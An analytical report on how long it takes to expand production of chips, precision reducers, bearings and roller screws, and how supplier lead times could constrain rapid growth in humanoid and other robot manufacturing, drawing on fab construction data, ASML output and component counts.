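# How long it takes to expand world production of chips, bearings, motors and mined metals, and how fast suppliers could respond to a surge in robot manufacturing

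## What is a capacity lead time, and why would a growing robot industry depend on it?

A capacity lead time is the time from the decision to build new production capacity, such as a factory or a mine, until that capacity delivers usable output at its planned rate. It matters most to an industry that grows faster than its suppliers, because that industry soon needs more parts and materials than existing plants can make. Robotics may become such an industry. It is small today, but output of some types of robot is doubling in less than a year, and robot makers buy most of their parts and materials from firms that also serve car makers, aircraft makers and electronics companies.

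Interest in the question comes partly from the idea that robots may come to build robots. The research organisation Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that once AI-directed robots can do all physical work, robot factories can build more robot factories, and growth becomes self-reinforcing. Forethought pictures a whole set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can reproduce only as a group, rather than a single robot copying itself. A complete set would have to include chip plants, bearing works, chemical plants and mines, and no robot maker owns anything close to that. A robot industry would therefore probably automate final assembly first, since it controls that step, and keep buying chips, precision parts, chemicals and metals from conventional suppliers, meaning today's firms, run and staffed mainly by people.

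Robot makers' actions so far fit this order. Tesla and Figure AI both plan production lines on which robots do some of the work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Assembly can already be quick without robots doing the work. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter article by Evidence Engineering, describes a line in Foshan, China, that has assembled one humanoid every 30 minutes since late March 2026, with a target of 10,000 a year. At that pace, meeting the target would take about 5,000 hours a year, or 14 hours a day. According to the article, the line's real limit is the supply of actuators, gearboxes and magnets, but the newsletter is weak evidence for such a general claim.

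CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Commerce Department that no country has a vertically integrated supply chain for robots, and that robot makers' orders are rarely large enough for a supplier to set up a business line for them. Robot makers design many of their own actuators, the units that move the joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says they do this because nobody yet sells a ready-made equivalent. Even companies that design a part in-house depend on suppliers. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, but Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected its Optimus robot.

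Estimates that ignore suppliers give much higher figures for how fast robots could multiply. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd started from the 90 million cars that the world makes each year, at about 1,500 kg each. If converted car plants could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make close to a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Todd added that some other input might become the bottleneck. One reader replied that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck, since a car plant depends on layers of outside suppliers for its motors, pumps, seats and drive trains. The reader offered no data, but the objection seems right, because a tonne of car contains few of the precision gearboxes and force sensors that a tonne of robot needs.

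### From the decision to full output

The capacity lead time starts when a firm commits to build, but firms may hesitate for a long time before that. According to McKinsey, volumes of humanoid robot parts are too low to justify dedicated production lines, but without the cheaper parts those lines would make, the robots stay too expensive to sell in volume. Suppliers also have reason to doubt announced plans. CSET recalls that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn said in 2011 that it would deploy a million robots by 2014, but it had deployed only 40,000 by 2016. A robot maker that is short of parts has to wait through any such hesitation as well as the lead time itself.

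Next, the firm needs a site, planning and environmental consent, a power connection, and lenders or shareholders who will pay for a plant that earns nothing until it opens. A brownfield project, which adds to or converts an existing site, can often avoid some of the work that a greenfield project, on a new site, requires.

The most useful construction times for robot factories come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI. It gives six to nine months as the fastest time for a new factory in China, ten to twelve months as the usual time there, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. One of the study's main reference points is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Those eight months exclude getting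 permits and finance beforehand and reaching full output afterward, so they are only part of a capacity lead time as defined here. Many published lead times have similar gaps, and two figures are comparable only if they start and stop at the same events.

Denain and Rivière regard the building as the smaller part of the job. The firm must also install precision equipment, work out the production process and train its staff, though training can overlap with construction. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy P3 and the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports that the supply of high-precision grinding machines limits how fast makers of robot screws can expand. The capacity lead time of a screw plant therefore includes the wait for a grinding machine and, if the machine's maker is also at full capacity, part of the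 time that maker needs to expand.

The next step is qualification, in which a buyer tests whether a new line's output meets specification before ordering in volume. McKinsey lists long qualification cycles among the reasons makers of strain-wave gearboxes, a compact type common in robot joints, cannot add capacity quickly. Buyers have good reason to test for a long time, because wear appears only as parts run. In tests of two-legged humanoids, Bezold and colleagues found that wear in the moving parts caused a notable loss of precision.

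The last stage is ramp-up, in which the plant climbs from first output to its planned rate, and it can take a long time. Agility Robotics built its RoboFab factory to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière put its current output at 150 to 500, which may reflect a shortage of orders as much as production problems. Tesla had a building ready for Optimus, the former Model S and X hall in Fremont, California, but was still installing its first lines there in July 2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and Musk called the robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

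A delivery lead time, by contrast, is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. Trade reports tend to use "lead time" for both, which leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a gearbox maker finishes 1,000 units a month, needs three weeks to make each one, and has 12,000 on order. A new customer will wait about a year, nearly all of it in the queue. If the maker opens a second line of the same size, the wait halves. If customers cancel half of the orders, the wait also halves, even though capacity hasn't changed. A quoted delivery time of 52 weeks is therefore evidence of a backlog, and is little help in estimating how long a new plant would take.

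Some buyers also wait longer than others. Robot makers order many kinds of part in small numbers, and CSET expects suppliers to favour their main customers, such as aerospace companies, when demand from those customers rises.

### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimated world output of five types of robot in 2025. The doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double, here on the 2022 to 2025 trend.

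| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the humanoid trend. It starts from a tiny base, and growing from a few hundred units to a few thousand is far easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are a poor basis for predicting what factories and warehouses will order. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which they call much more speculative than their other projections. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because demand for inspection,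 security and surveillance drives it.

The 2026 counts have kept up with the trend so far. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The Chinese news site ITHome reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) that the third quarter added over 16,000, about as many as the whole of 2025, and brought the year's total above 38,000. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 for the full year, about three times its 2025 count, which would mean a doubling time of a little over seven months.

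Other estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while the market researcher IDC estimates nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance puts the figure above 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). With output doubling every six months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals only about four months of growth.

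The disagreement about what the robots are used for is a bigger problem. Counterpoint assigns over 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 18% to factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two firms probably classify the same robots differently, since a robot rented out for shows is arguably commercial. A parts supplier deciding whether to build a new plant would want to know how the robots are used, because demand from shows and laboratories could fade quickly.

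The market for robotic arms is steadier. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' yearly count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

### What a humanoid contains

There is no standard parts list. Designs differ, and each company puts together its own set of components, which is one reason why suppliers cannot count on large orders. The broad types of part are the same everywhere, though, and McKinsey gives a range for each one's share of the total cost of parts:

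- Actuators, 40 to 60%. Each usually combines an electric motor, bearings, a position sensor and either a reducer or a screw. The motor generally uses rare-earth magnets, which are strong permanent magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. A reducer is a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A planetary roller screw, a ground screw with rollers, turns rotation into strong straight-line motion. CSET counts 20 to 30 or more actuators in a typical humanoid. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in the body and another 50 in its newest hands.
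- Sensors, 10 to 20%: cameras, sometimes laser rangefinders, motion sensors for balance, force sensors at the joints, and touch sensors in the fingers.
- Computing and control, 10 to 15%: one or more processor boards that run the AI, plus small control chips for the individual joints.
- Structure, 5 to 10%: a frame of aluminium or steel, with carbon fibre, magnesium or titanium where weight matters, and plastic covers.
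- Battery, 5 to 10%: a lithium-ion pack, typically of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours.

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. The parts for one robot cost between $30,000 and $150,000.

A part's share of a robot's cost is a poor guide to how much it could delay production, because a robot that lacks one cheap sensor cannot ship. The parts also depend on earlier layers of supply, each with its own capacity lead time. Magnets need rare-earth mines and refineries, motor windings need copper, and chips need silicon wafers and very pure chemicals. Denain and Rivière judge that most components are far from running short, with precision reducers the main exception, but they looked at finished components, not at the mines and chemical plants further back in the supply chain.

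### How far demand moves while a plant goes up

If demand doubles every *T* years, a plant that takes *L* years to build opens into a market 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large as when its owner decided to build it. With *T* = 1, the factor is 1.7 for a plant that takes nine months, 4 for two years and 8 for three years. A one-year doubling time is a useful case because Forethought tentatively estimates that an industry of self-reproducing robots would have a doubling time on the order of a year. The table adds three of the current trends.

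| Lead time | Doubling in 6 months (humanoids) | Doubling in 10 months (quadrupeds) | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 98 months (robotic arms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 16 | 5.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 64 | 12 | 8 | 1.3 |

A three-year wait is therefore a minor planning problem for suppliers of robotic arms. But if a supplier's customers double their orders every year and new capacity takes two years to build, the supplier must commit now to four times today's capacity, before customers have placed those orders. If growth stops just after the supplier commits, three quarters of that capacity will stand idle. If the supplier builds only enough for today's orders, it will meet a quarter of demand when the new capacity opens. The formula does not show whether such gaps cap the growth of robot production or only delay it, since suppliers can forecast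 demand and start the next plant before the last one opens.

The factor also applies only to what robot makers buy, which for most parts is a small share of the market. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world now makes, Denain and Rivière estimate. If robots account for 1% of demand for a part and all other demand stays constant, three yearly doublings of robot demand raise total demand by 7%, which a supplier could often cover with overtime and spare machines. After seven doublings, robot makers want more of the part than all other buyers together, and the eighth doubling raises total demand by more than half in a single year.

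## How long does it take to add chip production?

A new chip factory, or fab, takes roughly two to four years from the start of design and permitting to its first production wafers, and another one to two years to reach its planned output. Adding capacity therefore takes about three to six years, whereas a robot factory in China usually takes about a year to build. Robot makers buy too few chips today to need their own fabs. They depend on capacity that chipmakers built for phones, cars and data centres, and they may have to wait when buyers in those larger markets want more.

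### Which chips a robot needs

Most of the chips in a humanoid are mature chips, made with older, coarser manufacturing processes. Every powered joint needs a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) to run its control loop, power transistors to switch the current to the motor, a driver chip to operate those transistors, and sensor chips to measure position and current. A typical three-phase motor uses six power transistors, so the 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus would need about 170, not counting the hands. Finer processes would do little for these transistors, because they mainly have to carry a heavy current without overheating.

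A robot's onboard computer must run large AI models quickly on battery power, so it needs leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest and finest processes. Each robot has only one or two of these processors, but they come from the same few companies that make phone processors and AI accelerators. The largest of these companies is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs.

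By a rough calculation, robots would use little of this capacity. Suppose a robot's main processor measures 4 square centimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 140 of them, and if two thirds work, a million robots need about 11,000 wafers. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET policy brief, estimated that leading-edge chipmakers such as Samsung and TSMC could produce roughly 500,000 wafers in five months. At that rate, the processors for a million robots would take about three days. The mature chips may use more silicon in total. If each power transistor takes up a tenth of a square centimetre, the 170 in the body cover about four times the area of the processor.

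Leading-edge capacity is harder to add than capacity for mature chips. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in volume, all three depend on the Dutch company ASML for a critical machine, and each new process produces many defective chips at first. Dozens of companies make mature chips, using processes they have run for years and sometimes second-hand machines. They can often raise output by adding machines to an existing clean room.

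Chipmakers have less incentive to invest in mature chips than in AI chips, even though fabs for mature chips are quicker to build. Buyers of AI chips are signing long-term agreements, which give chipmakers the confidence to build. A microcontroller may sell for a dollar or two, and its maker has to worry that a new fab will open during a glut. A robot maker could therefore face a shortage of mature chips simply because nobody had decided to build the fabs.

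### From permits to the first wafers

Most discussion of how long fabs take relies on two sets of figures, which seem to conflict. VerWey used an industry database to find 635 greenfield fabs that began construction in 1990 or later and had started production by December 2020. They took an average of 682 days, about 22 months, from the start of construction to production. The second set comes from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's breakdown by region.

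| Region | VerWey: construction start to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte's figures: construction only | Exyte's figures: permits, design and construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey adds the Middle East) | 690 days (23 months) | 24 months | 34 months |
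| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – |
| Americas (Exyte: US only) | 736 days (24 months) | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 days (26 months) | 16 months | 23 months |

The 736-day average covers the Americas as a whole, though later reports often quote it as the US average, as TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) does. For the United States alone, VerWey found that the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, though the later figure is based on only 22 fabs. In the 2010s, China averaged 675 days across 95 fabs and Taiwan 642 across 27. Size seems to matter less than location. Fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 days in China and 731 in Taiwan, close to the average for fabs of all sizes.

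In VerWey's data, a Taiwanese fab can take 21 months from groundbreaking to production. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives only 19 months, even though it also counts permits and design. Its figure is lower because it ends at "handover", when the builder passes the plant to its owner, who still has to get the machines working.

Combining the two sets of figures gives a better estimate of the total time from the start of permitting to production. In Exyte's figures, construction starts six months into a Taiwanese project and 14 months into an American one. Adding VerWey's averages for the 2010s gives a total of about 27 months in Taiwan and 44 months in the United States. The same figures imply that production starts about eight months after handover in Taiwan and six months after it in the United States, which is a plausible time for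 installing and testing machines.

This is only an approximation, since the two sets cover different fabs and years. It doesn't work for Europe, where Exyte's construction time alone is longer than VerWey's average time to production, perhaps because European projects have slowed since the 1990s. Exyte's end point is also uncertain. Semiconductor Digest, reporting a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz, says the 38 months for the US end when a fab can start wafer production. If so, the US total is closer to 38 months than 44.

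Exyte has helped build close to 300 fabs, so its figures deserve some weight, but Blaschitz used them to promote a digital planning service that Exyte sells. Exyte's totals also assume the shortest time for permits and design, which the company estimates take 14 to 20 months in the United States. If none of that work can overlap with construction, a slow permit would add as much as six months.

Other evidence also points to a long wait before construction in the United States. A White House advisory council found in 2017 that permitting can take 12 to 18 months for larger fabs, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Local opposition can add to this delay. Environmental reviews and residents' protests held up projects including a Micron memory fab in New York and an SK Hynix plant in Indiana before work began, according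 to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*.

Once construction starts, Taiwanese builders save time by working around the clock, which American and European builders generally don't do. Taiwanese crews also have more practice. Blaschitz said Taiwanese drawings omit half the detail found on Western ones because the crews already know what to do. That experience would be hard to transfer quickly to a country that builds a couple of fabs a year.

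VerWey's data leave out expansions of existing fabs, which companies such as TSMC and Samsung often build. These brownfield projects can reuse land, permits, power and water connections, and trained staff, so 27 months is probably too long an estimate for a Taiwanese chipmaker adding to its own site.

### From a finished building to full output

A large fab may have a clean room of 40,000 square metres with 2,000 machines for printing, etching, coating and cleaning wafers. Each machine needs about 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals, water and exhaust, or about 100,000 in all. According to Exyte, equipment accounts for more than 80% of a fab's total cost. A company can save time by moving in the first machines while builders finish the rest of the plant.

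By October 2026, TSMC had completed the building for its second fab in Arizona and was installing machines, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC plans to begin high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, nine to twelve months later.

Engineers then run test wafers until the chips' electrical behaviour matches the specification, and buyers run their own qualification tests. The car industry's standard for chips includes many tests, one of which runs samples from three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Robot makers have no equally established standard, but those whose machines work near people may well ask for similar evidence.

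Moving an existing design to a different fab can take far longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new leading-edge process, then one or two more to qualify it and ramp up production, according to Tom's Hardware. A robot maker whose processor comes from a fully booked TSMC line therefore can't quickly move the design to Intel or Samsung, even if they have spare capacity.

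Ramp-up is slow partly because each chip takes months to make. A wafer typically spends about three months in the fab and may go through more than a thousand steps, and packaging and final testing take weeks more. Engineers who change an early step may wait most of those three months to see its full effect on finished chips, so they can complete only about four full rounds of correction a year. They save time by measuring wafers partway through and by running short test sequences, but some defects appear only at the end.

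Most of that correction aims at yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple standard model, the yield *Y* depends on the area of the chip, *A*, and the number of defects per unit of area, *D*:

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

Suppose a new line has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A processor of 4 square centimetres then has a yield of 14%, while a microcontroller of 0.1 square centimetres has a yield of 95%. If engineers cut the defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the processor's yield rises to 67% and the microcontroller's to 99%. The same machines then produce nearly five times as many working processors, but only 4% more working microcontrollers. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show why raising yield can take up much of the ramp-up for large leading-edge chips and hardly affects the ramp-up for small chips made with mature processes.

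### A quick fab and a slow one

TSMC has recently opened two fabs outside Taiwan with well-documented dates. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes mature chips for cars and cameras, and its first Arizona fab makes leading-edge processors.

| Stage | Kumamoto | First Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces the project | November 2021 | May 2020 |
| Construction begins | April 2022 | April 2021 |
| Milestone during construction | Opening ceremony, February 2024 | First machines arrive, December 2022 |
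| Volume production begins | December 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| From construction start to production | 32 months | 42 to 44 months |
| From announcement to production | 37 months | 53 to 55 months |

The Kumamoto fab met the production date that TSMC gave at the start, but it took 13 months longer to reach production than VerWey's average for Japan. Much of the praise for its speed came around the opening ceremony, ten months before volume production. Press reports that date a fab by its opening can make it seem almost a year faster.

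TSMC first planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the date to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install the machines, but it started in the fourth quarter of 2024. The difference from Kumamoto therefore comes partly from the local workforce and partly from the more complex process.

Some fabs are delayed for reasons that have little to do with construction. TrendForce reported in early 2024 that Samsung had delayed its Texas fab to 2025 because it hadn't received American subsidies, and that Intel had moved its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026. A year later Intel postponed the Ohio fab again, to 2030 or 2031, to match its spending to demand. Averages that include such projects overstate how long a fab would take if its owner were in a hurry.

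### What chipmakers expected in 2026

Wei was asked in 2026 about competition from Terafab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk is developing with Tesla and SpaceX. According to SemiWiki, he replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". He had a commercial reason to discourage a rival, but his estimate matches the record of TSMC's own fabs and the combined data from VerWey and Exyte.

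Some of TSMC's announced dates look faster. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it would build another fab for its 3-nanometre process in Tainan, Taiwan, and start commercial production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC already has a large group of fabs in Tainan, can copy a process it runs there, and had probably done much of the planning before the announcement, so this is close to the best case for a leading-edge fab. The date also marks the start of production rather than full output.

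TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC expects capacity for its 2-nanometre processes to more than double in 2027. Even when new fabs have a lead time of several years, a company can double output in one year if it committed to them early enough. To judge whether demand will last, TSMC has sent staff to the United States to check how far its customers' customers have got with building data centres and securing power for them.

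The quickest way for TSMC to make more 3-nanometre chips is to convert equipment from its 5-nanometre lines, as it is doing in Taiwan. This avoids the wait for a new building but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips. Robot makers that use processors a generation or so behind the newest could therefore lose supply even if total chip output grows.

Terafab has the most ambitious schedule. Musk is aiming for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Even if Terafab meets that schedule, it wouldn't reach full output until 2029 or 2030 by Wei's estimate of ramp-up times. If it succeeds, Tesla would have a source of chips partly under its own control.

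Leading-edge chip supply will probably stay tight for the next few years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reported that TSMC's supply was likely to remain tight for the next three years. Memory chips are also short because of AI demand, and several very large new memory fabs are due to open only in stages over the coming years.

### The machines that make the chips

A chipmaker with land, permits and money still needs machines, and the companies that make them may have no spare capacity. The best-documented case is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a wafer, and EUV machines use very short wavelengths to print the layers with the finest detail.

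ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. News reports sometimes give 44 for 2025 because they leave out four "High-NA" machines, a newer type with optics that print finer detail. The figures below count only the standard type, called low-NA. The last three come from ASML's second-quarter results (ASML, 2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
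| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | ASML is studying this increase |

If ASML reaches 110, its output will have grown by a factor of 2.5 in three years, a doubling time of about 2.3 years. That is fast for such a complex machine, and faster than ASML expected to have to grow. In January 2026 the company forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, and by July it had raised the forecast to €43 billion to €45 billion.

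ASML is getting this growth from its existing buildings. A few quarters before July 2026, each EUV machine spent about 22 weeks in the clean room for assembly and testing, and the company is working to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. With the same number of assembly bays, that cut alone would raise output by about 40% (22 / 15.5 ≈ 1.4). ASML is shortening its tests, converting some research space to production, and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks.

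Capacity can also grow faster than the number of machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). An earlier model printed 160 wafers an hour and the current one prints 230. A model due in early 2027 will print up to 260, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own, which add capacity sooner than a new machine or fab would.

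Even with these measures, ASML said in October 2026 that it wouldn't be able to meet demand fully in 2027 or 2028. It had broken ground on a major expansion in Eindhoven the month before, but the first phase won't be complete until 2029, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML could therefore raise output by about half in a year by using its existing space better, but it needs about three years to add much new space. Machines built in the new halls would then take several months to assemble and would have to be installed and tested at the customer's fab, so they probably wouldn't produce many chips before 2030.

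A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine now waits more than a year for delivery. Assembly and testing take less than half of that time, and most of the rest is spent waiting in the queue or for parts. The machine is then shipped in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and takes months more to reassemble and calibrate. Chipmakers avoid some of the delay by ordering before their buildings are ready, and some have already asked to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

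ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers of its own, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to expect far fewer orders for immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water and serve both leading-edge and some mature processes. Demand rose instead. ASML's output of these machines was low in the first half of 2026, and it planned to catch up in the second half, ending the year with about 130, the same as in 2025. The wrong forecast delayed growth by about half a year, even though ASML and Zeiss already had the factories and the know-how.

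The supply of lithography machines for mature chips looks less tight. ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines, an older family that includes the immersion type, fell from 374 in 2024 to 279 in 2025, mainly because chipmakers bought fewer of the simpler models. ASML has therefore recently built about a third more of these machines in a year than it sold in 2025. If robot makers needed many more microcontrollers and power chips, lithography would probably not be the first obstacle, but a fab also needs etching, coating and inspection machines from other companies, as well as photoresists, gases and blank wafers.

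### How long mature capacity took in the car-chip shortage

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 is the best recent test of how quickly production of mature chips responds to demand. Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed their factories, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles. Car sales recovered within months, but by then chip production lines were full. Industry trackers estimate that the shortage cut vehicle production by around ten million in 2021, often because carmakers lacked a microcontroller worth a few dollars.

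Chipmakers first reallocated the capacity they had. TSMC said in 2021 that it would make 60% more microcontrollers that year than in 2020, mostly by giving them priority on existing lines. This was quick, but it left less capacity for other customers. Most fabs were already running at capacity, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, so a lasting increase required new lines.

Expansions at existing sites took about two years. In April 2021 TSMC approved new lines for 28-nanometre chips at its site in Nanjing, China. It planned to start production in the second half of 2022 and reach 40,000 wafers a month by mid-2023. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries broke ground on another fab at its Singapore site in June 2021 and opened it 27 months later, in September 2023, after the worst of the shortage was over.

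The greenfield fab in Kumamoto came even later. TSMC announced it about a year into the shortage and began volume production there in December 2024, four years after carmakers started to run short of chips. Part of that delay was time spent deciding. If TSMC had committed at the end of 2020 and built at the same pace, the fab would have opened in early 2024, which would still have been too late to help much.

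The German supplier Bosch was better placed because it had decided in 2017 to build a fab in Dresden for reasons unrelated to the shortage. The fab started production in July 2021, six months ahead of plan, and began making car chips that September.

By 2024 many makers of mature chips had too much stock. Customers had ordered more than they needed while supplies were short, and they used up their inventories before buying again. In December 2024 the American company Microchip, a major producer of microcontrollers, announced that it would close one of its fabs in Arizona.

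## How long does it take to add precision bearings, gear reducers and screws?

A reducer maker with room in an existing building can raise its capacity by half, or double it, in about a year. A new plant takes about a year and a half to open in China, and the largest recent Japanese project was scheduled to take about four years from announcement to full output. Adding capacity for planetary roller screws probably takes 18 to 30 months, because a maker may first have to wait one or two years for imported grinding machines. These times are mostly shorter than for a chip fab, but robots would use a much larger share of the supply of these parts than of chips. The world's entire output of precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

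### How makers produce the parts, and which steps are slow

A ball bearing has two steel rings with balls rolling in grooves between them. The maker forges the rings or cuts them from tube, turns them on a lathe, and hardens them by heating and rapid cooling. Hardening warps the steel slightly, so grinding machines bring the grooves to within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the intended shape. Finally, the maker measures the rings, chooses balls whose size gives the right clearance, and tests the assembled bearing for noise and vibration.

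Factories make standard bearings on automated lines that may run a single size for weeks. Robot joints also need thinner types, such as crossed-roller bearings. Each roller in these sits at right angles to the next, so one bearing can take loads from several directions. Thin rings bend during hardening and again when a machine clamps them, so manufacturers have to grind them more slowly.

A strain wave reducer has three main parts. A thin steel cup has teeth around the outside of its rim, a rigid ring around it has teeth on the inside, and an oval plug with a flexible bearing turns inside the cup. The plug presses the cup's teeth into the ring's teeth at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint:

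200 / (202 − 200) = 100

The cup bends with every turn of the motor, and a small flaw in its wall or teeth can grow into a crack. The maker therefore has little room for error in machining the very thin wall and many fine teeth. *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an older page from the Japanese space agency JAXA about the market leader, Harmonic Drive Systems, describes skilled staff measuring parts and machining them again, mostly by hand.

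Newer plants rely more on machines. Laifual, a Chinese manufacturer, plans a plant that would make 800,000 strain wave reducers a year. It would have about 28 lines for the cups, 28 for the rings, 40 for the plugs, 10 for bearings and 3 for heat treatment, according to Laifual's Hong Kong listing document (2026). Each cup line would make about 29,000 parts a year and each plug line about 20,000. Machining needs far more equipment than heat treatment, and the plug needs the most lines even though it looks like the simplest part.

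The other two common types of reducer are sturdier. A planetary reducer has small gears that circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. A cycloidal reducer, also called an RV reducer, has lobed discs that wobble inside a ring of pins. Makers of both cut the parts from steel, harden them and grind the surfaces that touch. EMAG's *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast*, a brochure from a German machine-tool company, lists turning, hobbing (cutting teeth with a rotating tool) and grinding among the steps for a planetary gear. Makers of car gearboxes use the same steps, so production of planetary reducers should be the easiest to expand.

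In a planetary roller screw, small threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. They spread the load over many points of contact, so a small screw can push hard. The rollers have to match closely, because one that is a few micrometres too large carries too much of the load and wears out early. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* lists the steps for making the shaft as turning, grinding and then thread grinding, in which an abrasive wheel gives the thread its final shape. The nut is harder to make because the wheel has to work inside a narrow hole on a long, thin spindle that tends to vibrate. The maker then sorts the parts into matching sets, assembles them and tests each screw for friction and play.

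The Chinese reducer maker Leaderdrive (绿的谐波, 2026), which is moving into roller screws, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that thread grinding is the main obstacle to making them in volume.

### How many robots present output could supply

Denain and Rivière compared world output of each part with the number that one humanoid needs. They estimate output of about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and their typical humanoid uses 6 of the first and 4 of the second:

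3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

Both types have the same ceiling, so making more of only one would not let manufacturers build more robots unless designers could substitute it for the other. The table compares the ceilings with McKinsey's ranking of the parts most likely to become bottlenecks.

| Part | Humanoids a year if robots took all present output | McKinsey's bottleneck risk |
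|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | not ranked |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | lower than for strain wave |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | high |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | high |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1,250,000 | medium |
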